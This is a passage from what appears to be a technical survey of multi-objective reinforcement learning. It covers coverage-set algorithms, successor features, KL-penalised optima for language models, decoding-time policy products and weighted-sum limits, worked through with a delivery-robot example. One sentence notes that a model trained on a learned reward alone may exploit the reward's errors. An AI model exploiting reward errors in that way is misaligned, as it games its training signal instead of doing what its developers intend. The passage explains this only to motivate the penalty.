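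### Optimistic Linear Support

Optimistic Linear Support lets an operator cover all of the infinitely many weightings, with a guarantee, by solving a finite number of them. Roijers and colleagues remarked in their survey that a way to do this would be a "nontrivial result". Alegre and colleagues, whose 2022 paper sets out the method step by step, trace it to *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015). That paper computes a convex coverage set instead of a set that covers the whole Pareto front, partly because the convex set's properties allow faster algorithms. For the robot, the convex set leaves out Detour.

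The algorithm first solves the extreme weightings, where one objective has all the weight. It then finds the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes from one to another. At each corner weight, it computes the gap between the upper and lower bounds, and it solves the weighting with the largest gap next. The robot needs five runs:

| Run | w | Lower bound before the run | Upper bound before the run | Result |
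|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | Careful, 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | none | Fast, 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | Balanced, 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 6.375 | 7.125 | nothing better, 6.375 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 6.625 | 7.375 | nothing better, 6.625 |

After the second run, the lines for Careful and Fast cross at 0.5, so the algorithm solves that weighting. It finds Balanced, which beats both of them there and whose line crosses theirs at 0.375 and 0.625. Solving those two weightings yields no better policy, so the algorithm stops with Careful, Balanced and Fast, which form a complete convex coverage set.

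The algorithm can ignore all other weightings because the stored policies fall furthest short of V* at a corner weight, a theorem that Alegre and colleagues credit to Cheng's 1988 doctoral thesis. If the algorithm can't improve on the stored policies at any corner weight, it can't improve on them at any other weighting. To see why the theorem holds, consider two objectives. Between neighbouring corner weights, a single stored policy is best, so the lower bound on V* is a straight line. Subtracting a straight line from the convex function V* leaves a convex function, which is largest at one end of the interval. With more than two objectives, the intervals become flat-sided regions and the corner weights are their corners.

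Every run either finds a new policy or confirms a corner weight, so the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of its corner weights. The robot's coverage set has 3 policies and 2 corner weights.

An operator with less time can stop early. After three runs the robot's set is already complete, but the operator knows only that no weighting loses more than 0.75, the largest remaining gap. The last two runs reduce this bound to zero. If the underlying learning algorithm finds policies that are only within ε of the optimum, the finished set is within ε of optimal at every weighting.

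*Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) applies the same geometry to a concave function instead of the convex V*, because the optimal value is concave when a planner minimises costs. Between two solved weightings, the greatest possible regret occurs where their tangent lines cross. The method repeatedly adds the weighting with the largest upper bound on regret.

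Ties complicate the definition of the set. Another robot policy worth (4.5, 7.5) would tie with Careful and Balanced at w = 0.375 and be suboptimal at every other weighting. Hayes and colleagues include such a policy in the convex hull, the set of all policies that are optimal for at least one weighting, but a coverage set can leave it out. They note that coverage sets can therefore be much smaller than the convex hull.

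### Computing the whole set at once

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, avoid choosing weightings. In their example, a guinea pig in a maze can reach one of four stashes of food, with hay and carrot amounts of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). It should go to the first stash if hay gets more than 0.6 of the total weight, to the second if carrot does, and to the third otherwise. No weighting makes the fourth stash best. Their algorithm finds the three useful stashes in one computation.

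Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each action in each state, but Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm keeps a set of value vectors. To update an action's set, it collects the vectors for every action in the next state and discards those that aren't best at any weighting. It then multiplies the remaining vectors by γ and adds the immediate reward vector.

For example, suppose the robot delivers one parcel and then enters a street from which its four policies have their usual values. The algorithm discards Detour's (4, 7). With γ = 0.9, the other three become (10, 0.9), (7.3, 5.4) and (2.8, 8.1). If chance decides which of two streets comes next, the robot can choose a different continuation in each, so with three vectors per street the algorithm must form all nine combinations, weighted by the streets' probabilities, and then discard the useless ones again.

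To prove that the algorithm is correct, Barrett and Narayanan fix a weighting w and take the best weighted score in each set. The update then reduces to ordinary value iteration for the single reward w · r. The algorithm in effect runs value iteration for every weighting at once.

The computation needed rises steeply with the number of objectives. If each set has n vectors and there are d objectives, an update on sets takes up to roughly n^d times as much computation as an ordinary update, for even d. With six objectives, doubling n multiplies this factor by 64. Barrett and Narayanan consider five or fewer objectives manageable, and suggest saving time by ruling out weightings that nobody would use, such as negative ones. In the worst case, every policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some weighting, so no method can keep the set small. Optimistic Linear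 Support has the practical advantage of working with any single-reward learning algorithm, and it can stop early with a known error. Barrett and Narayanan's method gives the set for every state, which matters if the robot may start anywhere.

Both methods have counterparts in planning with partial observability, where the agent can't see everything that affects its reward. Barrett and Narayanan imagine that only one objective counts, that the agent never learns which, and that objective i has probability wᵢ of being the one. The expected reward is then the usual weighted sum, and V* is the optimal value as a function of the agent's beliefs. Roijers and colleagues point out that only some planning methods carry over, because a method that plans only for the agent's current belief solves only a single weighting.

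### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

A value vector describes a policy from the start of a run. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store the same information for every state and first action. The successor features of a policy π are

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards

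where rₜ is the reward vector at step t. The action's value at any weighting is then w · ψ^π(s, a), so when the weights change, the agent can re-evaluate all its stored policies by simple multiplication. Barreto and colleagues call the components of rₜ features. Alegre and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning successor features for these tasks is equivalent to learning the value vectors of a multi-objective problem.

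Generalised policy improvement combines the stored policies. In each state, the agent scores every available action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = the action a that maximises the largest of w · ψ^π₁(s, a), …, w · ψ^πₙ(s, a)

The agent repeats this at every step, so it may use one policy's forecast now and another's later.

Suppose the robot starts at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a fork where it must choose between Fast's route, worth (10, 1), and Careful's route, worth (2, 9). If it turns right, it must follow Balanced's route, worth (7, 6). The operator has stored only the policies for w = 1 and w = 0, which both turn left. At equal weights, turning left scores 5.5 under either stored policy, but turning right scores 6.5. A robot using generalised policy improvement therefore turns right and gets the optimal value, which neither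 stored policy achieves.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. If the agent uses the new rule for only one step and then follows whichever stored policy has the highest score, it does at least as well as it would by following any one stored policy from the beginning. By the same argument, using the rule for a second step can't make things worse, and repeating this indefinitely gives the combined policy. If the stored scores are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, errors of 0.1 can weaken it by as much as 2.

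The combined policy isn't always optimal, because the scores assume the agent will return to a stored policy after one step. Suppose turning right leads to a second junction, where the robot can continue along Balanced's route or turn back. Both stored policies turn back there and, having lost time, end up with (9, 1) and (2, 8). Turning right at the first junction then scores 5 under either policy, so the robot turns left and gets 5.5 instead of 6.5.

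### What an incomplete set can cost

Alegre and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that generalised policy improvement is optimal at every weighting if the stored policies form a convex coverage set. By the guarantee, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and one of those is already optimal. Picking the best stored policy would also be optimal in that case, so the method is useful mainly while the set is incomplete.

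For that case, Barreto and colleagues bound the loss by the distance from the new weighting w to the nearest solved weighting wᵢ:

loss ≤ 2 × φ × (distance from w to wᵢ) / (1 − γ)

Here φ is the greatest length of any reward vector, and the stored scores are exact. Moving from wᵢ to w changes the reward at each step by at most φ times the distance between them. This can raise the optimal value and lower the old policy's value, each by up to the same amount, so the bound has a factor of 2. Alegre and colleagues combine this with the fact that the loss never exceeds that of the best stored policy, and take the smaller of the two limits.

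The distance bound can be very loose. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns at most one parcel point and one comfort point per step. If the robot has solved w = 0 and w = 1, the distance bound on its loss at w = 0.5 is 20. The convexity bounds limit the same loss to 9.5 − 5.5 = 4, and the best stored policy actually loses 1. But the distance bound still applies when the new weighting isn't a mixture of solved ones, where convexity gives no upper bound. It also lets an operator guarantee any chosen accuracy in advance by solving a fine enough grid of weightings.

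*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) uses the combined policy to decide which corner weight to solve next. Optimistic Linear Support ranks corner weights by how much solving them might gain, while this algorithm ranks them by how much the combined policy is guaranteed to gain over the best single stored policy. At the robot's first junction, in the version with one right turn, the possible gain at equal weights is 4 and the guaranteed gain is 1. A corner weight with a guaranteed gain of zero stays on the list, so the algorithm still finds a complete set in finitely many steps if each run finds an optimal policy.

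### The option keyboard

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) write in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They show how an agent can behave optimally at every weighting without storing a policy for each member of the set. The option keyboard, which Barreto and others introduced in 2019, adds a second policy that chooses a weighting in each state. The agent then applies generalised policy improvement with that weighting instead of the one it is trying to optimise.

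This solves the problem of the two junctions. The chosen weights may be negative, so at the first junction the second policy can put −1 on parcels and −0.1 on comfort. Turning left then scores −2.9 (from Careful's (2, 9)) and turning right scores −2.8 (from (2, 8)), so the robot turns right. At the second junction it switches to equal weights. Continuing then scores 6.5 and turning back scores 5, so it continues. The robot reproduces Balanced from two stored policies, whereas a coverage set would need three.

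The 2025 algorithm decides which policies to store. It trains the second policy on the corner weights until it stops improving, then looks for an action that would do better at one of those weightings than anything the keyboard achieves. If it finds one, the stored policies can't express optimal behaviour, so it trains another policy at that weighting. Alegre and colleagues prove that the final set is no larger than a convex coverage set and lets the keyboard behave optimally at every weighting. The theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller set, and the agent also has to learn the second policy, so experiments have to measure how much training the method saves.

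The keyboard can also handle a non-linear reward if, in every state, the best action is one that an optimal policy for some weighting would take. That weighting may differ from state to state, as when an agent must collect all the items of one type before touching those of another.

### Bounds from separately solved rewards

Sometimes an operator has the optimal values for each objective but no successor features. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, give bounds for this case. Let Qᵢ* be the best achievable value of an action on reward i, and let Qᵢ^μ be the worst, which the agent can learn by training on the negative of the reward. If the new reward is a sum of the old ones with non-negative weights cᵢ, then its optimal action value lies between

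- the largest, over i, of cᵢQᵢ* plus the sum of cⱼQⱼ^μ over all the other rewards j, and
- the sum of cᵢQᵢ* over all the rewards.

The upper bound holds because no policy can beat the best value on any component. The lower bound holds because the policy that is best for reward i gets Qᵢ* on that reward and at least the worst possible value on the others. For the robot at equal weights, these bounds are again 5.5 and 9.5. The lower bound matches the earlier result only because Fast has the lowest comfort score and Careful the fewest parcels. If the operator also allowed a poor policy worth (3, 0), Vora and Zhang's lower bound at w = 0.75 would fall from 7.75 to 7.5, while Fast would still score 7.75. Re-evaluating stored policies therefore gives a bound at least as good, but it requires knowing how each policy performs on every objective.

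Vora and Zhang use the bounds to remove actions before training. If one action's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound in the same state, the second action can't be optimal there. They tighten both bounds by looking ahead one step at a time and assuming the best or worst reachable next state. Because of this assumption, the method removes fewer actions when outcomes are more random.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same upper bound as part of a general theory of combined rewards. It is the inequality from the previous section for the optimal value of a sum, applied to each state and action. They also give a lower bound, which subtracts a correction equal to the optimal value of an auxiliary task. For a weighted sum, the reward in that task works out as

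γ × E[ Σ cᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ*(s′, a) − maxₐ Σ cᵢ Qᵢ*(s′, a) ]

where s′ is the next state. The first term lets each objective have its own favourite action, and the second makes them share one. The correction is therefore zero if the objectives always agree about what to do, and grows as their disagreements accumulate. Computing it exactly means solving another reinforcement-learning problem, though dividing the largest auxiliary reward by 1 − γ gives a quick, cruder limit.

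Adamczyk and colleagues also consider an agent that takes the action with the highest interpolated value. They bound the agent's loss, but it can be substantial where objectives conflict. At the robot's first junction, turning left leads to either 10 parcels or 9 comfort points, and interpolation gives it a value of 9.5 even though the robot can't have both. Turning right gets 6.5, so the agent turns left and ends up with 5.5. Generalised policy improvement avoids this mistake because it scores each action under policies the robot can follow.

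### Fitting a smooth curve

Kusari and How instead predict the values at new weightings by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a curve through the known values. It assumes that nearby weightings have similar values, which the continuity of V* justifies when the solved weightings are close together.

The curve must still be wrong near the kinks. With commonly used covariance functions, a Gaussian process predicts a curve that has a gradient everywhere, so it can't match the robot's V* on both sides of w = 0.625. Solving more weightings reduces the error, but only slowly at the kink itself. If the nearest solved weightings are 0.1 apart with the kink midway between them, linear interpolation is too high by 0.2 at the kink. Halving the spacing halves this error, whereas it would cut the error to about a quarter for a function whose slope changes smoothly.

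A smooth curve can also predict an optimal value lower than one the operator already knows is achievable. A parabola through the robot's values of 9, 6.5 and 10 at weights 0, 0.5 and 1 predicts 7.5 at w = 0.75, where Fast scores 7.75, and 7 at w = 0.25, where Careful scores 7.25. A Gaussian process would give different numbers, but the standard method doesn't force its curve to be convex or keep it from falling below the scores of stored policies. Its error bars depend on the assumed smoothness too.

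An operator who has stored the value vectors can correct some of these errors by moving any prediction outside the two bounds to the nearer bound. This makes the parabola exact at 0.25 and 0.75. It doesn't correct the error at the kink at 0.375, where the true value is 6.375, because the prediction of 6.56 lies within the bounds of 6.375 and 7.125.

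## Proofs: how a penalty for leaving a reference policy smooths the dependence

Kinks appear in the optimal value because the best policy can change abruptly as the weights change. Developers of language models usually start from a reference policy, often a model already trained to imitate good answers, and penalize the new policy for moving away from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. The penalty also prevents these abrupt changes and makes the optimal value a smooth function of the objective weights.

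The charge is a number β, the penalty strength, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π_ref is the reference policy and y runs over all possible responses to a prompt. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

### The optimal penalised policy

In the simplest case, a complete response counts as a single action with reward vector r(y). The penalised value is

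V_β(w) = the maximum, over all policies π, of E_π[ w · r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the best policy, multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(w · r(y)/β) and rescale:

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp( w · r(y)/β ) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the average of exp(w · r/β) under the reference policy. Taking logarithms gives w · r(y) = β log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(w). If we substitute this into the quantity to be maximised, it becomes

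β log Z(w) − β KL(π ‖ π_w)

for any policy π. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when π is π_w. So π_w is the only optimal policy, and V_β(w) = β log Z(w).

For the delivery robot, suppose the reference policy picks each of the four policies with probability 1/4, and β = 1. At w = 0.375, where Careful and Balanced tie, the optimum is a mixture:

| Policy | Score at w = 0.375 | Probability |
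|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.375 | 4.9% |
| Balanced | 6.375 | 36.5% |
| Careful | 6.375 | 36.5% |
| Detour | 5.875 | 22.1% |

The average score is 6.17 and the penalty is 0.17, so the penalised value is 6.00, compared with 6.375 without a penalty. Even Detour, which is not best at any weighting, keeps a substantial share of the probability.

The optimal policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy could already produce. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability, but the probability of a particular long response can be extremely small.

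### Gradient and curvature

The derivative of β log Z(w) with respect to the weight on objective i is the average of rᵢ(y) under π_w, so the gradient of V_β is the expected reward vector of the optimal policy. With finitely many responses, this gradient exists at every w because Z(w) is a positive sum of exponentials. Kusari and How's theorem is true for V_β, although it is false for V*.

At w = 0.375, the robot's expected rewards are 4.66 parcels and 7.07 comfort points, so the slope is about −2.41. Without the penalty, the slope jumps from −7 to 1 at that weight.

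Differentiating again gives the covariance of the rewards divided by β:

∂E[rᵢ]/∂wⱼ = Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/β

where the expectation and covariance are those under π_w. This measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change of weights. For the robot at w = 0.375, the variance of parcels minus comfort points is 18.4. With β = 1, raising w by 0.01 therefore raises the slope by about 0.18.

When i and j are the same objective, the covariance is a variance, so even a small increase in an objective's weight, with the others fixed, raises its own return unless every response that the reference policy might give has the same reward on that objective. A small increase in one objective's weight also lowers the return of any objective that covaries negatively with it.

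If the weights change from w to w′, the log-odds of any response y against another response y′ change by (w′ − w) · (r(y) − r(y′))/β. When w rises from 0.35 to 0.40, the odds of Balanced against Careful are multiplied by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.1. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) gives a similar formula for the log-probability of a single response, but leaves out the change in Z(w). This omission doesn't affect the odds, because Z(w) cancels, but it does affect the probabilities.

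When the weights stay fixed and the penalty loosens, the derivative of E[rᵢ] with respect to 1/β is the covariance of rᵢ with the weighted score w · r, which can change sign as β falls. At w = 0.55, the robot averages 5.75 parcels under the reference policy, 6.77 at β = 1 and 7.28 at β = 1/3, but the average falls to 7 as β approaches zero. Loosening the penalty at first takes probability mainly from Careful and Detour, which deliver few parcels, and later from Fast, which delivers the most. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) proves a matching first-order rule for a single penalised training step, and notes that an objective may improve early in training and get worse later.

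The penalty also makes it easier to interpolate the optimal value between weightings. V_β is still convex, because each policy's penalised score is a linear function of the weights minus a penalty that doesn't depend on them. If the second derivative of V_β is at most c, linear interpolation between weightings a distance h apart overestimates V_β by at most ch²/8. The robot's slopes range from −7 to 9, so their variance is at most 64 and c is at most 64/β. With β = 1 and weightings 0.1 apart, the error is at most 0.08.

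### How the kink returns

As β shrinks, the change in slope happens over an ever narrower range of weights:

| Penalty strength β | Slope at w = 0.35 | Slope at w = 0.375 | Slope at w = 0.40 | Second derivative at w = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.85 | −2.41 | −1.93 | 18 |
| 0.1 | −6.04 | −3.00 | 0.04 | 159 |
| 0.01 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 | 1,600 |
| No penalty | −7 | none | 1 | none |

Near the tie, the log-odds of Balanced against Careful are 8(w − 0.375)/β, so Balanced's share of their combined probability rises from 10% to 90% as w increases by about 0.55β. At β = 0.01, that is a change of 0.0055 in the weight, which an operator could hardly distinguish from a jump.

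As β approaches 0, V_β(w) approaches V*(w). A policy that always gives response y incurs a penalty of β log(1/π_ref(y)), so V_β(w) falls short of V*(w) by at most the penalty for the best response. This penalty is at most 1.39β for the robot, but it can be far larger for a language model. If the best response has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, always giving it incurs a penalty of 100β, or 10 points of reward even at β = 0.1. A very large β keeps the robot's policy close to the reference policy, which averages 5.75 on both objectives and so scores 5.75 at every weighting.

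*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which concerns models trained to reason, reports that several recent papers argue for removing the penalty. Its own method keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model. If each round reaches the exact optimum and that optimum becomes the next reference, the formula for π_w implies that the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(k w · r(y)/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, so the near-kink returns even though β stays fixed.

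### Multiplying single-objective optima

Let πᵢ be the penalised optimum when objective i has all the weight, so πᵢ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β). Raise each πᵢ to the power of its weight and multiply:

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ = π_ref(y) exp( w · r(y)/β ) / ( Z₁^w₁ × … × Zₙ^wₙ )

The reference policy appears to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which is 1. The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling the product to sum to 1 gives exactly π_w. An operator who has solved each objective separately, using the same reference policy and β, can in principle get the optimum for any mixture of weights without more training.

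At equal weights and β = 1, the product gives a probability of 48% to Balanced, a compromise that has a probability of only 4.7% in the parcels-only optimum and 4.2% in the comfort-only optimum. Averaging those two probabilities would give about 4.5%. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe products as consensus-seeking for this reason. They prove that the normalised product has the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from its components.

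The same algebra gives the exact error of linear interpolation:

V_β(w) = Σ wᵢ V_β(objective i alone) + β log Σ π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ

The last sum measures how much the single-objective optima overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and smaller otherwise, so its logarithm is never positive. For the robot at equal weights, interpolating between 7.78 and 8.66 gives 8.22, but the true value is 5.86. The overlap is 0.094, and its logarithm, −2.37, accounts for the difference up to rounding.

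### Why the identity fails token by token

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers spread the penalty over the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, and the per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. The product is harder to compute, because rescaling it requires a sum over every possible response. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call computing this sum "nearly impossible". The usual shortcut is to multiply the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale, choose a token and repeat.

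The shortcut leaves something out. If h is the text so far and t is a candidate token, the exact probability of t is proportional to

π₁(t | h)^w₁ × … × πₙ(t | h)^wₙ × F(h, t)

where F(h, t) is the overlap of the models' predictions for everything that follows t. The shortcut treats F as equal for all candidates, so it overrates tokens after which the models disagree. Another way to see the error is that the shortcut divides by a new normaliser at each step. Each normaliser depends on the text so far, so different responses end up divided by different amounts.

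The error can be large at the robot's first junction, where left leads to the fork between Fast's and Careful's routes and right leads to Balanced's. Suppose the reference policy picks each route with probability 1/3, β = 1, and the objectives have equal weights. The parcels-only and comfort-only optima both turn left 95.3% of the time, the first mostly to take Fast's route and the second mostly to take Careful's. Multiplying one step at a time therefore gives a 4.7% chance of turning right, while the exact optimum turns right 57.6% of the time. The missing factor F is 1 on the right and only 0.037 on the left, because the two policies mostly take different routes at the fork.

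Chan and colleagues show this problem using GPT-2, an early language model. They combined its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who were both. Compared with the whole-response product, the step-by-step product put too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the correlation with the model's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.958 for the whole-response scores and 0.090 for the step-by-step scores. The example is small and uses prompts instead of trained policies, but the cause is the same: "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, whatever comes later.

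The shortcut is exact when a response is a single token, or when F is the same for every candidate. Otherwise it is an approximation, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) present it as one in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They mix a trained model with its own reference policy to imitate a different β, and they write the per-token normaliser as a function of the text so far. Shi and colleagues instead look for the single response with the largest product. That search needs no normaliser, but they do it greedily, token by token. At the junction, a greedy search would turn left, although Balanced has the largest product of the three routes.

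### Divergence correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, had already worked out the missing term for agents that act over many steps. Their agents earn a bonus for acting randomly, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the optimal penalised value of action a in state s for objective i alone. Hunt and colleagues prove that the optimal action value for mixed weights is

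Q_w(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − C(s, a)

where the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −βγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)^w₁ × … × πₙ(a′ | s′)^wₙ × exp( −C(s′, a′)/β ) ]

The average is over the next state s′, and the sum is over the actions a′ available there. The proof starts value iteration from the interpolated values Σ wᵢQᵢ with C = 0. Each round leaves the interpolated part unchanged and updates only C, so the limit has the stated form. After one round, C measures how much the policies differ in the next state. Further rounds add the differences in later states.

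At the junction, ignoring discounting, turning left is worth 9.31 for parcels alone and 8.31 for comfort alone. The interpolated value is 8.81, which is higher than the 6.5 for turning right. Subtracting the correction of −log 0.037, or 3.31, lowers the value of turning left to 5.5. Applying the reference probabilities to the corrected values gives a 57.6% probability of turning right, which is the correct result.

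Hunt and colleagues built a grid world with the same problem. One corner holds two separate rewards of 1, one for each objective, and the opposite corner holds a shared reward of 0.75. Both single-objective policies go to the first corner, and so does their product. At equal weights the shared reward is better, and the corrected policy goes to it.

They also extend generalised policy improvement and its guarantee to this setting. This method can undervalue an action, whereas the interpolated values behind the product can overvalue one. At the junction it turns right 73% of the time.

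The correction C depends on the state, the action and the weights, so the agent must learn it as an additional function. Hunt and colleagues note that this gets harder with more than two objectives. They tried learning C only at equal weights and multiplying it by 4w(1 − w) at other weights, a rule they derive from assumptions they admit are unjustified. At w = 0.25 in the junction, this rule gives 2.48 instead of the true 1.98. For a language model, C would be a function of the text so far and the next token. Chan and colleagues avoid learning it by generating several partial responses in parallel, reweighting them as they grow and copying the promising ones. Their samples converge to the exact product as the number of partial responses increases.

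With many steps, the gradient of the penalised value is still the optimal policy's value vector. The curvature becomes a discounted sum over steps, in which each term is the covariance of the value vectors that follow the agent's possible actions, divided by β. Randomness in the environment adds nothing to the covariance at a step, because changing the weights doesn't affect that randomness.

### Checking the derivation in PRISM

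*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the product identity to justify PRISM, a method for training language models on several rewards. PRISM trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy for responses that fail on any of them. To write a response, it takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' logits (raw scores for each possible next token) and subtracts γ times the negative policy's logits. The positive policies' weights must sum to 1 + γ, where γ is not a discount factor.

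The derivation is correct for whole responses. Dividing by the negative policy is the same as giving it a negative exponent, and the reference policy still appears to the power 1. The mistake comes when Liang and colleagues move from whole responses to logits. They argue that the normalisers reduce to a constant that doesn't depend on the token. This is true of the normalisers for whole responses, which depend only on the prompt, but the exact next-token probability also contains F(h, t), which depends on the token and is missing from their formula. The junction with γ = 0 is a counterexample, where adding logits gives a 4.7% probability of turning right instead of 57.6%. With a negative policy, F can also be larger than 1, so the formula may underrate a token as well as overrate it.

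The training procedure also departs from the identity. Liang and colleagues train each policy with a clipped loss that limits the size of updates but contains no KL term, so the result may not be a penalised optimum. They also use the current combined policy as the reference for the next iteration, which makes the positive policies depend on the weights used during training, although the derivation treats them as independent of those weights.

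Suppose, as an ideal case, that PRISM has no negative policy, runs for ten iterations at equal weights on two rewards, and reaches the exact optimum in every iteration. If a user then asks for the first reward only, the result is the optimum for weights of 0.55 and 0.45, at a tenth of the original penalty strength, because the last reference policy already contains nine rounds of equal weighting. Real updates are smaller and less exact, so this example doesn't predict how much control a PRISM user has. The method may still work well, but only its measured results can show that, because the proof covers neither the training nor the token-by-token sampling.

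## Proofs: what a fixed weighted sum cannot select, express or protect

The delivery robot's Detour policy, worth 4 parcels and 7 comfort points, is Pareto-optimal among the four policies but isn't best at any weighting, because it outscores Careful only if w is above 0.5 and Balanced only if w is below 0.25.

A robot that uses Careful on 60% of its runs and Balanced on the other 40% shows why. It averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4 parcels and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.8 comfort points. That is as many parcels as Detour and 0.8 more comfort points, so the mixture does at least as well as Detour at any weighting. The mixture's score is an average of the scores of Careful and Balanced, so at least one of those two does at least as well as the mixture, and therefore at least as well as Detour. The same reasoning applies to any finite list of policies. A policy on the list is best at some weighting with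 every weight above zero exactly when no mixture of the listed policies Pareto-dominates it.

The standard objection to weighted sums is that they cannot select policies like Detour, which sits in a dent in the Pareto curve between Careful and Balanced. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, argue geometrically that varying the weights finds points from all parts of the curve only when it is convex, meaning it has no dents. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection for reinforcement learning in *Scalar reward is not enough*, because the best compromise for a user may lie in such a dent.

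The objection holds if the operator must choose one of the four policies and use it on every run. But if the operator may mix them, the mixtures fill the dent and Detour is no longer Pareto-optimal, so the objection fails.

### Randomised policies

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a model with finitely many states and actions, the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set. These policies choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Every Pareto-optimal value vector is therefore optimal for some non-negative weights, and a robot doesn't need to pick a policy before each run and remember it until the run ends. Lu and colleagues present this as a correction to a belief, held for more than a decade, that the set has an irregular shape.

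One proof uses the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot reaches a crossing where it can dash or creep. Dashing always gets it across in one step, while creeping leaves it at the crossing two times out of three. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always creeps takes three steps there on average, and one that always dashes takes one. If the robot always creeps on 60% of runs and always dashes on the other 40%, it creeps 1.8 times and dashes 0.4 times per run on average. A robot with no memory that creeps with probability 1.8/2.2, or 82%, at each step has the same two averages. It therefore has the same value vector, because the expected rewards depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state on average.

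In practice, weights give little control over mixtures. The mixture worth (4, 7.8) is optimal only at the kink at w = 0.375, where Careful, Balanced and all mixtures of the two tie. An operator who sets exactly that weight may get any of them, and the slightest error makes only Careful or only Balanced optimal. Lu and colleagues identify both problems and add that most reinforcement-learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which take the same action every time they reach a given state, although almost all Pareto-optimal value vectors require randomness.

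Their remedy is to add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, which rewards the agent for randomising and leaves a single best policy at each weighting. The KL penalty of the previous section has the same effect but gives up some reward. At w = 0.375 and β = 1, the robot's penalised optimum averages 4.66 parcels and 7.07 comfort points, while a mixture of Careful and Balanced with the same number of parcels would earn 7.40. A smaller β reduces this loss but makes the behaviour more sensitive to the weight again.

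Some users will still want a deterministic policy. Suppose each policy has the same totals on every run, and the operator has promised the city at least 7 comfort points per run. The 60/40 mixture averages 7.8 but falls below 7 whenever it uses Balanced. Detour always meets the minimum and delivers twice as many parcels as Careful, the only other policy that meets it. Randomness can also be hard to justify to the people it affects, as in Grand-Clément's example of medical treatment.

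### Whether one reward is enough

The objection to weighted sums is part of a wider dispute about whether an agent needs more than one reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single reward can represent any goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes a separate hypothesis, that an agent which maximises one reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, language, social intelligence and most other abilities we associate with intelligence.

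Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence, and influence against territory, without being given weights for them. If several objectives are means to a single end, rewarding that end makes the weights unnecessary.

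Silver and colleagues also argue that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives or an aversion to risk. The reward can come from human feedback, so people can reward results they recognise as good without first defining them. They regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

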